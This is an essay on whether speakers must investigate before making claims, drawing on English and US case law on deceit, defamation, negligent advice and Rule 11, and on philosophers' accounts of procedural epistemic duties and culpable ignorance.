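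This argument concerns what listeners should believe, but it matters for speakers because they mostly pass on what they have heard. One of Levy's cases is a Twitter account supposedly run by an anthropology professor. In 2020 a neuroscientist announced that the professor had died of COVID-19, and people were furious with Arizona State University, which they believed had made her teach in person. The neuroscientist later admitted that she had invented the professor. A geneticist who had helped promote the account wrote that he and others "should have known". Levy disagrees, because the warning signs had innocent explanations and nobody can investigate everyone they meet online.

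Levy seems right about the people who believed in the professor and said how sorry they were. I am less sure about anyone who stated as a fact that the university had caused her death. They had the same evidence, but they were making a grave accusation based on claims from an account whose owner they had never met. They could easily have added that this was what she had told her followers.

The duty to investigate can be reconciled with most of what Levy says. Speakers can rely on other people's research, as the haematologist relied on her laboratory's. They also need to investigate very little when little is at stake. Using the numbers from the curry example, a speaker who is 97% sure needn't spend even ten seconds checking unless the harm from a mistake would be more than about 34 times the burden of checking. Mistakes about the weather, last night's football or the plot of a film rarely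 do anywhere near that much harm.

She also doesn't have to do the calculation each time, which would often take longer than reading the label. Levy says listeners protect themselves without much conscious effort, by staying alert for signs that something is wrong and becoming more vigilant when more is at stake. Speakers can do much the same. A host can chat all evening without checking anything, as long as she notices that the stakes have risen when a guest puts down his fork and asks what is in the curry.

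In that case she can also check without insulting anyone, because she only has to look at the box. If she rang the friend who had recommended the curry to ask whether he was sure about it, he might be offended.

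## What does the law require speakers to check?

Courts do not enforce a general duty to investigate before speaking. In the leading English case on careless advice, Lord Devlin accepted that people have a duty to speak honestly but no matching duty to speak carefully. Fitzgerald (1965) quotes him in *Liability in Negligence for Statement*, along with his remark that there is no general duty to act carefully either. In both speech and action, a person must take care only towards people who stand in some special relationship to her. The courts' requirements then range from believing what she says, however foolishly, to certifying with her signature that she has made a reasonable inquiry.

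### The tramway prospectus

In February 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth and Devonport issued a prospectus stating that a special Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses. But the Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused its consent for most of the line, and the company failed. Peek sued five directors for deceit.

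One director, a barrister, thought the Board had practically agreed already, since it had seen the plans and not objected. Another relied on what the company's solicitors had said at a meeting. William Derry said the need for consent had not occurred to him when the prospectus went out. The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for the statements in the prospectus.

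The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". The directors had believed what they said, so they had not committed fraud. Lord Bramwell added that a man who believes something on poor grounds may have reasoned badly but has done nothing morally wrong, which is the opposite of what Clifford had argued twelve years earlier.

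Clifford and the law are closer than this suggests. Herschell also said that if a speaker had "shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring into them", he would be as fraudulent as a liar. Clifford's shipowner would probably have failed this test if he had told the emigrants that his ship was sound. Herschell reasoned that such a speaker has no honest belief, whereas Clifford thought the shipowner had talked himself into a sincere one. Clifford's description seems truer to how people deceive themselves, but a judge has to infer what a defendant believed partly from how he investigated. Herschell accepted that some alleged beliefs are so groundless that a court should conclude the defendant never held them.

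The decision is therefore poor evidence that speakers are allowed to be careless. Herschell reached it "with some reluctance", because he thought people who ask the public for money ought to be vigilant about what they tell them. He saw much to be said for making this moral duty a legal one, but thought Parliament should do so, rather than judges calling careless men frauds. The following year, Parliament passed the Directors Liability Act, which made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them. Herschell's test for deceit is still good law, according to LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*. For over a century, English courts have therefore judged the same statement in a prospectus by different standards depending on whether the investor alleges fraud.

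### Accusing someone in public

Defamation law starts from a much harsher rule. In English common law, someone who published a false and damaging statement about someone else could be liable however carefully he had checked it. But on "privileged" occasions, when a speaker has a duty to speak or a legitimate interest in doing so, the courts protect him unless he acts with malice.

*Horrocks v Lowe* (1974) concerned a speech at a public meeting of Bolton's town council. Robert Horrocks, a Conservative councillor, chaired a company that had sold the town some land with a restriction on building. Officials forgot the restriction and let the land to a Conservative club, which had almost finished its clubhouse before anyone noticed. In the speech, Peter Lowe, a Labour alderman, blamed Horrocks for the mistake. The trial judge found that Lowe honestly believed everything he said but had shown "gross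 and unreasoning prejudice", and awarded Horrocks £400. The House of Lords decided for Lowe. Lord Diplock said that indifference to the truth "is not to be equated with carelessness, impulsiveness or irrationality" in forming a belief. He reasoned that people rarely form their beliefs by searching rigorously for all the evidence, and that the law has to accept them as they are.

American courts apply a similar test when the person accused is a public official. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an official who sues over a false statement about his official conduct must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court called this "actual malice", though the term does not refer to spite.

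In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether failing to check a story is reckless. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read out on television the answers a union member, Albin, had given to his questions. One answer falsely implied that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken part in crime. St. Amant knew nothing about the matter himself, had not asked others in the union who might have known, and thought he was not responsible because he was only quoting. The Louisiana Supreme Court found this reckless, but the US Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the test is whether the speaker himself had "serious doubts" about the truth of what he said, not whether a reasonably prudent person would have investigated before publishing.

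Justice Byron White, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged the complaint that this test "puts a premium on ignorance". He replied that a speaker can't win merely by swearing he believed the story. A jury may conclude he had doubts if his only source was an anonymous telephone call, or if he had obvious reasons to distrust his informant. Justice Abe Fortas disagreed and thought St. Amant had a duty to try to verify the charge, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *St. Amant v. Thompson*.

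Two other cases show how much the reasons for not checking can matter. In *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967), a magazine had accused Wally Butts, a college athletic director, of conspiring to fix a football game. Its source, Burnett, claimed to have accidentally overheard Butts on the phone with the rival coach. The magazine knew Burnett was on criminal probation but printed his story without independent support and without looking at his notes. The justices disagreed about the standard to apply, but a majority upheld the damages.

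In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), an Ohio newspaper reported a woman's claim that Daniel Connaughton, a candidate for judge, had offered her and her sister jobs and a holiday for their help in an investigation that embarrassed his opponent. Connaughton and several other witnesses denied it. The paper, which supported his opponent, never interviewed the sister, who was best placed to settle the matter, and didn't listen to a tape of the original conversation that he had supplied. The Supreme Court repeated that failure to investigate doesn't by itself prove actual malice, but held that deliberately avoiding the truth can, and that the jury could reasonably conclude the paper had done so. Herschell had drawn almost exactly the same distinction in England a century earlier.

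Private people get more protection. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had killed. A magazine described Gertz as a communist and falsely claimed that he had a criminal record and had helped to frame the policeman. Its managing editor did not try to verify any of this. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states could let private people recover for their actual losses without proving actual malice, as long as the publisher was at fault in some way. Most states have since adopted a negligence standard, so a jury in such a case can ask whether a reasonable person would have checked, a question White said juries should not ask about St. Amant.

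The justices gave two reasons for the difference. Officials and celebrities can usually answer back, because reporters will listen to them, and most chose public life knowing that people would criticise them. The second reason is stronger for a candidate than for a deputy sheriff, who probably did not expect to be mentioned in a campaign broadcast.

### Advice that someone will rely on

Hedley Byrne, a firm of advertising agents, had placed orders for a client, Easipower, on terms that made the firm liable for the cost. It asked its bank to find out whether Easipower was financially sound, and its bank asked Heller & Partners, Easipower's bank. Heller gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". Hedley Byrne relied on it and lost £17,000.

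The trial judge thought Heller had been negligent, but earlier decisions prevented him from awarding damages because the two firms had no contract. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords held that a speaker can owe a duty of care without a contract if he accepts responsibility for what he tells someone. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person who knows someone is relying on his judgment has three options. He can decline to answer. He can answer but make clear that he accepts no responsibility, or that he has not given the question "that reflection or inquiry which a careful answer would require". Or he can simply answer, and so accept some responsibility for answering carefully. These are nearly the same as the host's options of making no claim, hedging, or checking first.

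Heller won because it had disclaimed responsibility. Hedley Byrne learned from the words "without responsibility" that it could not sue, but not what the bank had examined. "I haven't looked into this" is a much more helpful hedge. Two businesses can be expected to know what "without responsibility" means. But in *Smith v Eric S Bush*, the House of Lords refused to enforce a surveyor's disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, partly because buyers like her commonly relied on such surveys and could not easily pay for another.

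Even without a disclaimer, the duty can require little investigation. A bank that gives a free reference has to be as careful as banks usually are with such references, but it need not make inquiries outside the bank, even if these would make the reference more reliable. Judges explained this in *Mutual Life v Evatt* (1970), a case that divided the Privy Council over the more basic question of whether someone who isn't in the business of giving advice has to be careful at all.

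Clive Evatt had a policy with an insurance company and asked it whether his investments in a related company, Palmer, were safe. The insurer could easily have found out, and knew he would act on its answer. It told him they were safe, and he lost his money. The judges held, by three votes to two, that the insurer only had a duty to answer honestly, because it was not in the business of giving investment advice and did not claim any skill at it. The majority thought a duty of care needed a professional standard to measure it by, and saw "no half-way house" between that duty and the duty to be honest.

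They relied on *Low v Bouverie* (1891), in which a man thinking of lending money asked a trustee what debts a beneficiary had already secured on a trust fund. The trustee mentioned some but forgot six mortgages, although the deed appointing him four years earlier listed them. The court required only an honest answer. The trustee is much like the host with the box on the counter. He only had to look at his own deed, which took no professional skill, so it is hard to see why a court would need a professional standard to judge whether he had been careless.

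The dissenting judges in *Evatt*, including Lord Reid, thought that someone can take care without having skill. They accepted that people owe only honesty when giving casual advice or chatting at a party. But they thought that if a customer asks a business for considered advice and it chooses to answer without warning him, it has a moral obligation to take some care, which courts should enforce. Later English judges have generally preferred the dissent, which also fits better with the idea that responsibility comes from inviting someone's trust.

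Friends can owe this duty too. *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference*, a digest of *Hedley Byrne* and related cases, includes *Chaudhry v Prabhakar* (1988), in which a woman asked a friend who knew something about cars to find her one that had not been in an accident. He noticed that the bonnet of one car had been damaged and repaired but did not ask about it, and he recommended the car. It proved unroadworthy, and the Court of Appeal held him liable, though he had done it all as a favour. (His lawyers had conceded that he owed her a duty, and one of the judges doubted whether they should have.)

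The courts pay close attention to who is relying on the speaker. In the UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro v Playboy Club* (2018), an Italian bank confirmed that a gambler, Hassan Barakat, could cover £1.6 million. It had no reasonable basis for this, since he only opened an account there two days later and never had any money in it. The Playboy Club in London let him cash cheques and lost £802,940. But the club had requested the reference through a sister company to keep the gambling secret, so the bank did not know the club was involved. The court held that the bank had assumed responsibility only to the sister company, which had lost nothing, so the bank did not have to pay damages.

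The listener's own carelessness can also prevent a duty from arising. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a borrower's solicitor sent the lender an email that wrongly described the lender's agreement with the borrower. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) explains that any prudent lender would have checked the email against its own records, so relying on it was unreasonable, and the solicitor had not expected the lender to do so. Morally, she still seems to have owed the lender some care over what she wrote. But the court was deciding which of them should bear a loss, and the lender could have avoided that loss by checking its own file.

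Most of these claims were for financial loss. The courts have been more willing to protect people from physical injury, and Lord Pearce admitted in *Hedley Byrne* that "economic protection has lagged behind". A host whose careless answer put a guest in hospital could not count on the leniency the judges showed the trustee.

### Opinions and signatures

*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) shows that a speaker may have to investigate a claim even when she states it only as her belief. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The US government later accused it of taking illegal payments under some of those contracts, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued the company.

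Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it is wrong. But a reasonable investor may infer something from the opinion about how the speaker formed it. If a company states "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, it may mislead people even if it believes the statement. Kagan thought the setting mattered, since investors expect more thought behind a formal document offering shares than behind an offhand remark. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to consider whether Omnicare had left out facts about how it formed its opinions.

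So "we believe" can weaken a claim about contracts but still give people the impression that someone has read the contracts. To remove that impression, a speaker has to add that she hasn't checked, as the host does when she says, "I think so, but I haven't read the box."

Lawyers in American federal courts have to vouch explicitly for their inquiries. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have evidence behind them. What is reasonable depends on such things as how much time she had. Until 1983 the rule required little more than good faith. The current rule lets a lawyer make a claim she cannot yet support if she specifically says that she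 expects to find the evidence later.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a motion filed in federal court in Wyoming cited nine earlier decisions, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had used an AI tool to add the citations and had not looked them up. Two colleagues whose signatures were also on the motion had not read it. The judge fined the first lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each.

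Under Rule 11, each signature certifies that the person signing has made an inquiry. A judge who saw three signatures on the motion had reason to think that three lawyers had checked it, when nobody had. The two colleagues might have replied that professionals have to trust each other, as a haematologist trusts her laboratory, but by signing they had certified that they made inquiries themselves.

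### What raises the standard

| What the speaker must do | Where courts require it |
|---|---|
| Believe the statement, without deliberately avoiding the truth | Deceit (*Derry*); privileged accusations (*Horrocks*); accusations against US public officials (*St. Amant*, *Harte-Hanks*) |
| Avoid being at fault, which usually means taking reasonable care | Accusations against private people in the US (*Gertz*) |
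| Take reasonable care towards those she accepts responsibility to | Advice and references (*Hedley Byrne*) |
| Have made the inquiry that her opinion implies | Opinions in US share offerings (*Omnicare*) |
| Make a reasonable inquiry and certify it | Documents lawyers present to US federal courts (Rule 11) |

A speaker's role matters partly because listeners infer from it what she has probably checked. People expect a lawyer to have read the cases she cites, but few would expect that of her client. Inviting someone to rely on a statement can create the same expectation even when the speaker has no special role, as in the case of the friend who recommended the car.

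Harm to a named person can raise the standard a speaker must meet, but it can also be outweighed. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), an insurance company gave a former employee such a damning reference that another company refused to appoint him. The trial judge found that the insurer had been careless but not malicious. If the man had sued for defamation, the insurer's honest belief would have protected it, as it protected Lowe. The House of Lords nevertheless let him sue for negligence, because an employer who writes a reference owes a duty of care to the person it describes. The standard the reference had to meet therefore depended on whether he sued for defamation or negligence.

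It is therefore risky to treat the table as a moral ranking of speakers. The tramway directors had an important role and invited the public to rely on them, yet they appear in the top row because Peek had accused them of fraud.

### Why freedom of speech can justify a lower standard

The advertisement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* sought support for the civil rights movement and described police action against protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. It contained several mistakes, which the newspaper could have found by checking its own files. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It thought the newspaper had been negligent at most, and that free expression needs "breathing space" because people who argue about politics inevitably get some things wrong.

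This might look like an excuse for carelessness, but the argument is mainly about people who have been careful. Suppose a local newspaper has thoroughly investigated a story about a corrupt mayor, and the story is true. If a careless falsehood is enough for liability, there may be one chance in twenty that a jury will wrongly decide that the story is false and that the reporters were careless. With damages of $500,000, the expected cost of publishing is

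0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000.

If the story would earn the paper $5,000, the paper will drop it, even though it has investigated as thoroughly as any duty could require. If the mayor must instead prove actual malice, and this reduces the chance of a mistaken verdict to one in two hundred, the expected cost falls to $2,500 and the paper can afford to publish. These figures leave out legal fees, which the paper might have to pay even if it won.

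When a paper drops such a story, the public loses more than the paper does, but the paper has no reason to weigh the public's loss. A legal standard that matched the moral one exactly could therefore silence many people who met it. In *Gertz*, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that false statements of fact have no constitutional value in themselves, but that the First Amendment requires courts to protect some of them in order to protect "speech that matters". The rule that protected St. Amant exists largely for speakers who check their claims more carefully than he did.

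Lord Diplock reasoned in *Horrocks* that if councillors could speak freely only when they had reasoned well, those who were impulsive or bad at weighing evidence would have to keep quiet, and so would many of the people they represent. This is a good reason not to penalise Lowe for prejudice, but it is no reason to admire his speech. Horrocks could still fairly complain that Lowe should have looked at the facts more carefully.

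The lower standard can also discourage speakers from checking, a problem that White's opinion does not entirely remove. If St. Amant had telephoned the union office and heard a convincing denial, he would have had serious doubts and could have been liable for going ahead. By not calling, he avoided that risk. *Harte-Hanks* closes this loophole for publishers who deliberately avoid the truth, but not for those who never think to ask. A speaker who cares about the person she is accusing still has good reason to call.

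The argument also does not protect all speech equally. Voters lose something if newspapers are afraid to criticise a mayor, but not if a lawyer has to look up the cases she cites. A company that sells shares can afford to check its prospectus and has its own strong reason to keep talking to investors. Telling a guest what is in his dinner is even further from the kind of speech that needs breathing space.

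## Is there a general duty to find out whether one's actions are wrong?

The law requires people to investigate only in particular settings, such as a share offering or a court filing. Some moral philosophers have thought that people should look into whatever they are about to do. Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the early eighteenth century, came close to this view in his *German Ethics* (1720). He held that people must do what makes themselves and others more perfect. He also thought that people want whatever they take to be good, so someone who is mistaken about what is good will sincerely pursue the wrong things. It follows that people have a duty to learn which actions are good and which are bad, even when they are not planning to do anything in particular.

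Kant's version applies only when someone is about to act. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he writes that nobody has to know whether every possible action is right or wrong, but a person who is about to do something must be certain, and not merely think, that it is permitted.

Kant's example is an inquisitor who is convinced that his faith is the only true one and has to judge a heretic who is otherwise a good citizen. If he sentences the man to death, Kant thinks he shows a lack of conscience, though some people would say he followed a mistaken one. Killing a man for his religious beliefs is certainly wrong, unless God has made an exception by some extraordinary command. The inquisitor knows of such a command only from old documents and the people who interpreted them, any of whom could have made a mistake. He may feel no doubt, but he would have found some if he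 had asked himself how he knew that God had commanded it.

The inquisitor can follow Kant's rule by letting the man go, but other people have no such safe choice. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, describes a president who has to sign or veto a bill. She consults economists, scientists and moral experts, thinks about it for as long as she can, and signs. For reasons nobody could have foreseen, the law does more harm than a veto would have done. She could not have been certain that either choice was right, so Kant's rule would have forbidden both. A duty she could meet would have to require care but not certainty.

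### Looking for what might make an act wrong

Rosen calls duties of this more modest kind "procedural epistemic obligations". Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, quotes his 2004 definition of them as requirements to "take certain steps to inform yourself" about matters that might affect whether your conduct is permissible. Her example is a driver who should check that nobody is behind the car before backing up.

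These duties have limits. In one of Rosen's examples, Ed strays onto private land while walking through the woods. He is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed clear signs along the boundary, but not if he watched for them and still missed them, even though he could have looked up the property lines at the municipal office beforehand. Rosen compares this with the law of negligence, which requires ordinary prudence, not "maximal prudence".

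The duty also doesn't depend simply on how easy it is to find out. Suppose someone has put a map of the property lines in Ed's backpack without telling him. He would only have to open the bag, but he has no reason to. But an expert trusted with an important decision may be at fault for not knowing something very difficult to discover.

Guerrero argues that how much people must find out depends on what they are going to do. Suppose Jack and Jill both want to know whether anyone is in an abandoned house, Jack because he is counting the town's residents and Jill because she is about to demolish it. It is enough for Jack to knock, put his head round the door and shout, but Jill should search every room, perhaps twice. Brandon, who is inviting the neighbours to a party, need not even wonder whether anyone is there.

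Guerrero calls a state of affairs a "blocker" for an act if it would make the act impermissible. The presence of someone in the house is a blocker for demolishing it, but not for holding a party down the street. He thinks people usually have to check for the obvious blockers for whatever they are doing. After a quick shout from the doorway, Jill might even be justified in believing that the house is empty. Guerrero would call her belief "unactionable", meaning that she could hold it but it would be wrong for her to demolish the house based on it.

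Some blockers are so obscure that nobody has to look for them. Guerrero imagines Clint, whose kitchen light has two switches. Flipping the eastern one also gives two people in New York heart attacks, through a causal route that nobody could guess. Clint has never asked himself whether he may use the eastern switch, and it would be strange to say that he should have.

### Ignorance of fact and ignorance of morality

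Jill already knows that it is wrong to crush people, so she only has to find out whether there are any in the house. Someone else might know all the facts and still not realise that what he is doing is wrong, and a general duty to investigate would seem to apply to him too.

Rosen doubts that trying to find out whether one's actions are wrong would often help. He imagines a lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells slaves and separates their families. Rosen assumes that nobody there had ever objected to slavery on principle, though everyone knew it was bad to be a slave. The lord may have been as reflective as anyone could reasonably expect, and it would have taken "a moral genius" to see through a practice that everybody accepted. Rosen concludes that the lord acted very wrongly but is not to blame. He says the same of an American father in 1952 who saves to send his sons to college but not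 his daughters, because he has never met anyone he takes seriously who would do otherwise.

Guerrero thinks this excuses the lord far too easily. Beating people and taking their children away is so serious that anyone who does it has to ask whether it is wrong, and it isn't especially complicated to work out that it is. Guerrero also cites Michele Moody-Adams, who argues that people in the ancient world questioned slavery more than the surviving texts suggest, since most of the writers had an interest in keeping it. He wrongly says that Aristotle argued against slavery in the *Politics*, where Aristotle defended it. But Aristotle also reports that some people considered slavery unjust, so at least some Greeks could question it. This is much weaker evidence about Sumer, well over a thousand years earlier.

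The father is easier to fault than the lord, because he could have asked his daughters whether they wanted to go to college. Asking required no exceptional moral insight, and the answer might have made him doubt his view of what girls need. The lord already knew that his slaves would rather be free. People can often make progress on a moral question by learning more facts, but someone who has the facts and draws the wrong conclusion may have nothing obvious left to investigate.

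Harman rejects the assumption that whether the lord is to blame depends on how well he inquired. On her view, many wrongdoers are blameworthy even though they believe their actions are permissible and have not mismanaged their beliefs. If she is right, a slaveholder can't escape blame by showing that he thought hard about slavery and consulted the wisest people he knew. The duty to think about what one is doing would remain, but meeting it would not guarantee that one was blameless.

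Sometimes a person inquires properly and still doesn't know. Guerrero's example is Douglas, who is thinking of killing a pig for dinner. Douglas wonders whether pigs matter morally in a way that would make this wrong, and makes a reasonable effort to decide, but can't. He has plenty of other things to eat, but he likes pork, so he kills the pig. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame, even if pigs turn out not to matter. He proposes the principle that someone who knows that she doesn't know whether an organism has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to.

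"Don't Know, Don't Kill" is less strict than Kant's rule, because it has an exception for people with a weighty reason to act. It covers how Douglas should act on the doubt he still has after investigating, so it isn't itself a duty to investigate. But a duty to investigate would be of little use to anyone who could ignore whatever doubt remained afterwards.

### Blame for not knowing

Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for failing to find something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John didn't know what the button did, so he seems to be to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. He might be if, for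 example, he threw away the instruction booklet without reading it when he started the job. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", because it caused his later ignorance.

If people are responsible only for what they do knowingly, he was to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he realised at the time that he ought to read it. If he didn't, we have to look for an earlier lapse that explains why, and ask whether he knew that was wrong. Rosen and Michael Zimmerman conclude that a person is to blame for any of these lapses only if they trace back to something he did while fully aware that he shouldn't.

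This would excuse a great many people. Rosen imagines Bonnie, who shoves a parent with two whining children into the gutter and steals their taxi. She knows she has no right to it but thinks that other people's rights don't count for much when she is in a hurry. Since they do count for much, Rosen thinks she too is acting from ignorance, and if she is not at fault for her mistaken view of what matters, she has an excuse. (In his story she caught her selfishness from a virus.)

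Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts two views about when people are culpable for their ignorance. "Volitionism" holds that they are culpable only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. "Attributionism" holds that they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. William FitzPatrick takes a third position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who considers his methods "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame for not knowing better if he could reasonably have been expected to inquire and failed to because of vices like arrogance or laziness. Neil Levy replies that Potter doesn't see these traits as vices, so from his own point of view he has no reason to question himself. Levy concludes that it isn't reasonable to expect him to.

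Levy's reply has some force in Potter's case, but whether someone is to blame for ordinary carelessness seldom depends on it. John might have thrown the booklet away because he wanted to go home, aware that it could contain something he needed but not thinking that it was wrong to throw it away. Several philosophers discussed in the encyclopedia, including Guerrero, accept that this kind of awareness is enough for blame. It is much more common than knowingly doing wrong, so fewer people would escape blame.

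Even if John is to blame for his ignorance, that doesn't settle how much he is to blame for the injury to Mary's arm. Smith (1983) distinguishes three traditional answers: culpable ignorance is no excuse for what someone does because of it, a partial excuse, or a full excuse. If it is a full excuse, John is to blame for discarding the booklet but not for starting the treadmill.

Whichever of these views is right, John should have read the booklet. Volitionists must assume he had some duty of this kind, since otherwise it wouldn't have been wrong to throw the booklet away. According to Harman, Rosen holds that people are to blame for ignorance only if they caused it by violating their procedural epistemic obligations. Rosen's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that people have such obligations. If it succeeds, people often violate them but are hardly ever to blame.

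### Where the duty comes from

According to Wieland, the duties of inquiry that philosophers have suggested enable people to comply with other duties. Pongiglione likewise derives the driver's duty to look behind the car from her duty not to hurt anyone. This view explains why Jill has more to check than Jack, but it has proved surprisingly hard to make precise, because on some theories people's duties depend on what they believe.

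Under a subjective deontological theory, a duty such as promise-keeping requires people to do what they *believe* will keep their promise. Such a theory is attractive because anyone can follow it, whereas a person can easily break a promise by accident. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that these theories are fatally flawed because they cannot properly require people to gather information.

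She first considers whether people might have a duty to inquire that doesn't depend on any other duty. She thinks every version of this idea gives poor advice, gives too little detail, or has no rationale. The alternative is a duty to inquire that derives from other duties. If someone has to be at the airport by 9:30 and can get there in time only by leaving before 8:45, they have a duty to leave before 8:45. Similarly, people might have a duty to gather information when this would lead them to fulfill their later duties better.

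If duties depended on the facts and nobody were in the house, searching it would make no difference to how well Jill fulfils her duties. She would then have no duty to search it, but she could discover this only by searching. It makes more sense for the duty to depend on what Jill believes or has reason to believe, and Smith attacks theories of this sort.

Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, sets out her argument and replies to it. Claire, a human resources manager, has to lay off one of two employees. Justice is best served by laying off whichever of them she believes to be less productive. If she has no idea who that is, the second-best solution is to lay off the more recent recruit, whom she knows to be Max. She can find out who is less productive if she looks into it, and she plainly should. Swenson uses numbers to stand for how much moral weight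 each action has:

- Claire investigates and lays off the person she believes to be less productive: +2.
- Claire doesn't investigate and lays off Max: +1.

On these values Claire has a derivative duty to investigate, because investigating leads to the +2. But Smith thinks a subjective theory can't justify these values. Until Claire investigates, such a theory doesn't require her to lay off the less productive employee, because she has no belief about who that is. She creates that duty by finding out, and if she doesn't find out, she creates a less weighty duty to lay off Max. She would fulfil either duty, so why should she create the weightier one?

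Smith compares Claire with Devon, who gets an email from Kate asking him to look after her cat next week and another from Fred asking him to look after his goldfish. Each can find someone equally good if Devon says no, but if he says yes, nobody else will feed the animal. A promise to Kate would be weightier, because letting the cat starve would be worse, but this gives Devon no reason to promise Kate rather than Fred. Smith's explanation is that breaking a promise has negative value, while keeping one has no value beyond what the act would have had without the promise, so keeping either promise is worth 0.

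She treats Claire's duties the same way, since Claire would also be creating them. The +2 and the +1 both become 0, so investigating no longer leads to anything better, and the theory cannot imply that Claire should investigate.

Swenson accepts what Smith says about Devon but denies that Claire's case is similar. He imagines two business owners, one who pays her staff a living wage and another who can't afford to, so pays as close to it as she can. Both do what they ought to do, but the second case is in some way regrettable. He explains this by saying that duties come with ideals, and with principles for approximating those ideals when someone can't achieve them. If Claire lays off Max without investigating, she only approximates the ideal of justice in layoffs. Devon achieves the ideal for promising, which is to keep all the promises he has made, whether he feeds the cat, the goldfish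 or neither. So Claire's two values can differ although Devon's are the same. Swenson adds that this doesn't require anything to have a value above zero, since falling short of an ideal could have a negative value.

Ideals can also compete. If Daisy researches clinics for her very ill daughter, she will find that the best one is far away, and taking her daughter there will mean breaking a promise to give a lecture. If she does no research, she can use the local clinic and keep her promise. Swenson says Daisy should do the research, because her duty to her daughter is the more significant ideal.

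He is surely right about Daisy and Claire, but his method doesn't explain much. He identifies an ideal by asking what would be regrettable, and he also says that failing in a duty to gather information will be regrettable. So anyone who already knows that Claire should investigate can find an ideal that fits. This shows that a subjective theory can be made consistent with a duty to investigate, but it would not help someone who was unsure whether she had one.

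Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, finds other gaps in Swenson's account. If Claire could learn who is less productive only by violating her employees' privacy, doing so would bring her closer to one part of the ideal but might make the whole layoff less just. The account also doesn't cover what to do if an investigation might give the wrong answer.

Lee-Stronach's own solution comes from decision theory. Claire may have no belief about whether Max or his colleague Mina is less productive, but she can still be about equally confident of each. For the sake of argument, he accepts Smith's claim that fulfilling a duty is worth 0, and gives laying off the wrong person a value of −1. If Claire doesn't investigate, she has about an even chance of choosing correctly:

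(0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × −1) = −0.5.

If she carries out an investigation that is 99% accurate and acts on what she finds, the expected value is

(0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × −1) = −0.01.

So she gains 0.49 by investigating, though neither result is above zero. On these numbers, she should investigate unless the burden of doing so, measured in the same units, is greater than 0.49. Investigating would be pointless if Claire were already 99% sure that Max was less productive. A 99% accurate report that it was Mina would then leave her evenly divided between them. She would have no more reason to lay off Mina than Max, so nothing she could learn would improve her decision.

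A strict subjectivist could object to the −1. If Claire knows nothing and lays off Max, she does exactly what the theory required. Lee-Stronach marks her down because Max may in fact be the more productive employee, whatever she believes. On his account, whether someone suffers an injustice depends on the facts, and Claire's confidence only determines how much weight to give the possibility. His account departs from the theories Smith criticizes, but it gives a better reason to investigate: Claire should look at the records because one of two people may unfairly lose a job. Smith remarks that people often can and should defer a decision until they have better information, and she objects to theories that cannot explain why.

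### Investigating the investigation

The simplest version of a general duty would be:

*Before doing anything, find out whether it would be wrong.*

Nobody could obey a general duty to find out whether an action is wrong before doing it, because finding out is itself an action. Before Jill searches the house, she would have to find out whether searching it would be wrong. Before making that inquiry, she would have to find out whether making it would be wrong, and so on, so she could never begin. She could not comply by staying in bed either, since people can do wrong by doing nothing.

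The regress would be less of a problem if one inquiry could cover many acts. Once Jill has worked out that looking round empty buildings does no harm, she needn't work it out again for each building. Even so, no earlier inquiry could have covered her first one, so she must have broken the rule at least once, presumably as a baby. That result is odd but not disastrous, since the regress is fatal only if every act needs its own inquiry.

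Exempting investigations from the duty would stop the regress, but some investigations are themselves wrong. Claire might have to read her employees' private messages to investigate, and it would be wrong for a doctor to go off to consult a textbook while her patient bleeds to death.

A better solution is to require inquiry only when there is a sign that an action might be wrong. Most investigating gives no such sign, so it needs no further investigation, but Claire should stop and think before opening someone's private messages. Kant himself wrote that people should not do anything that might be wrong, although he then demanded certainty.

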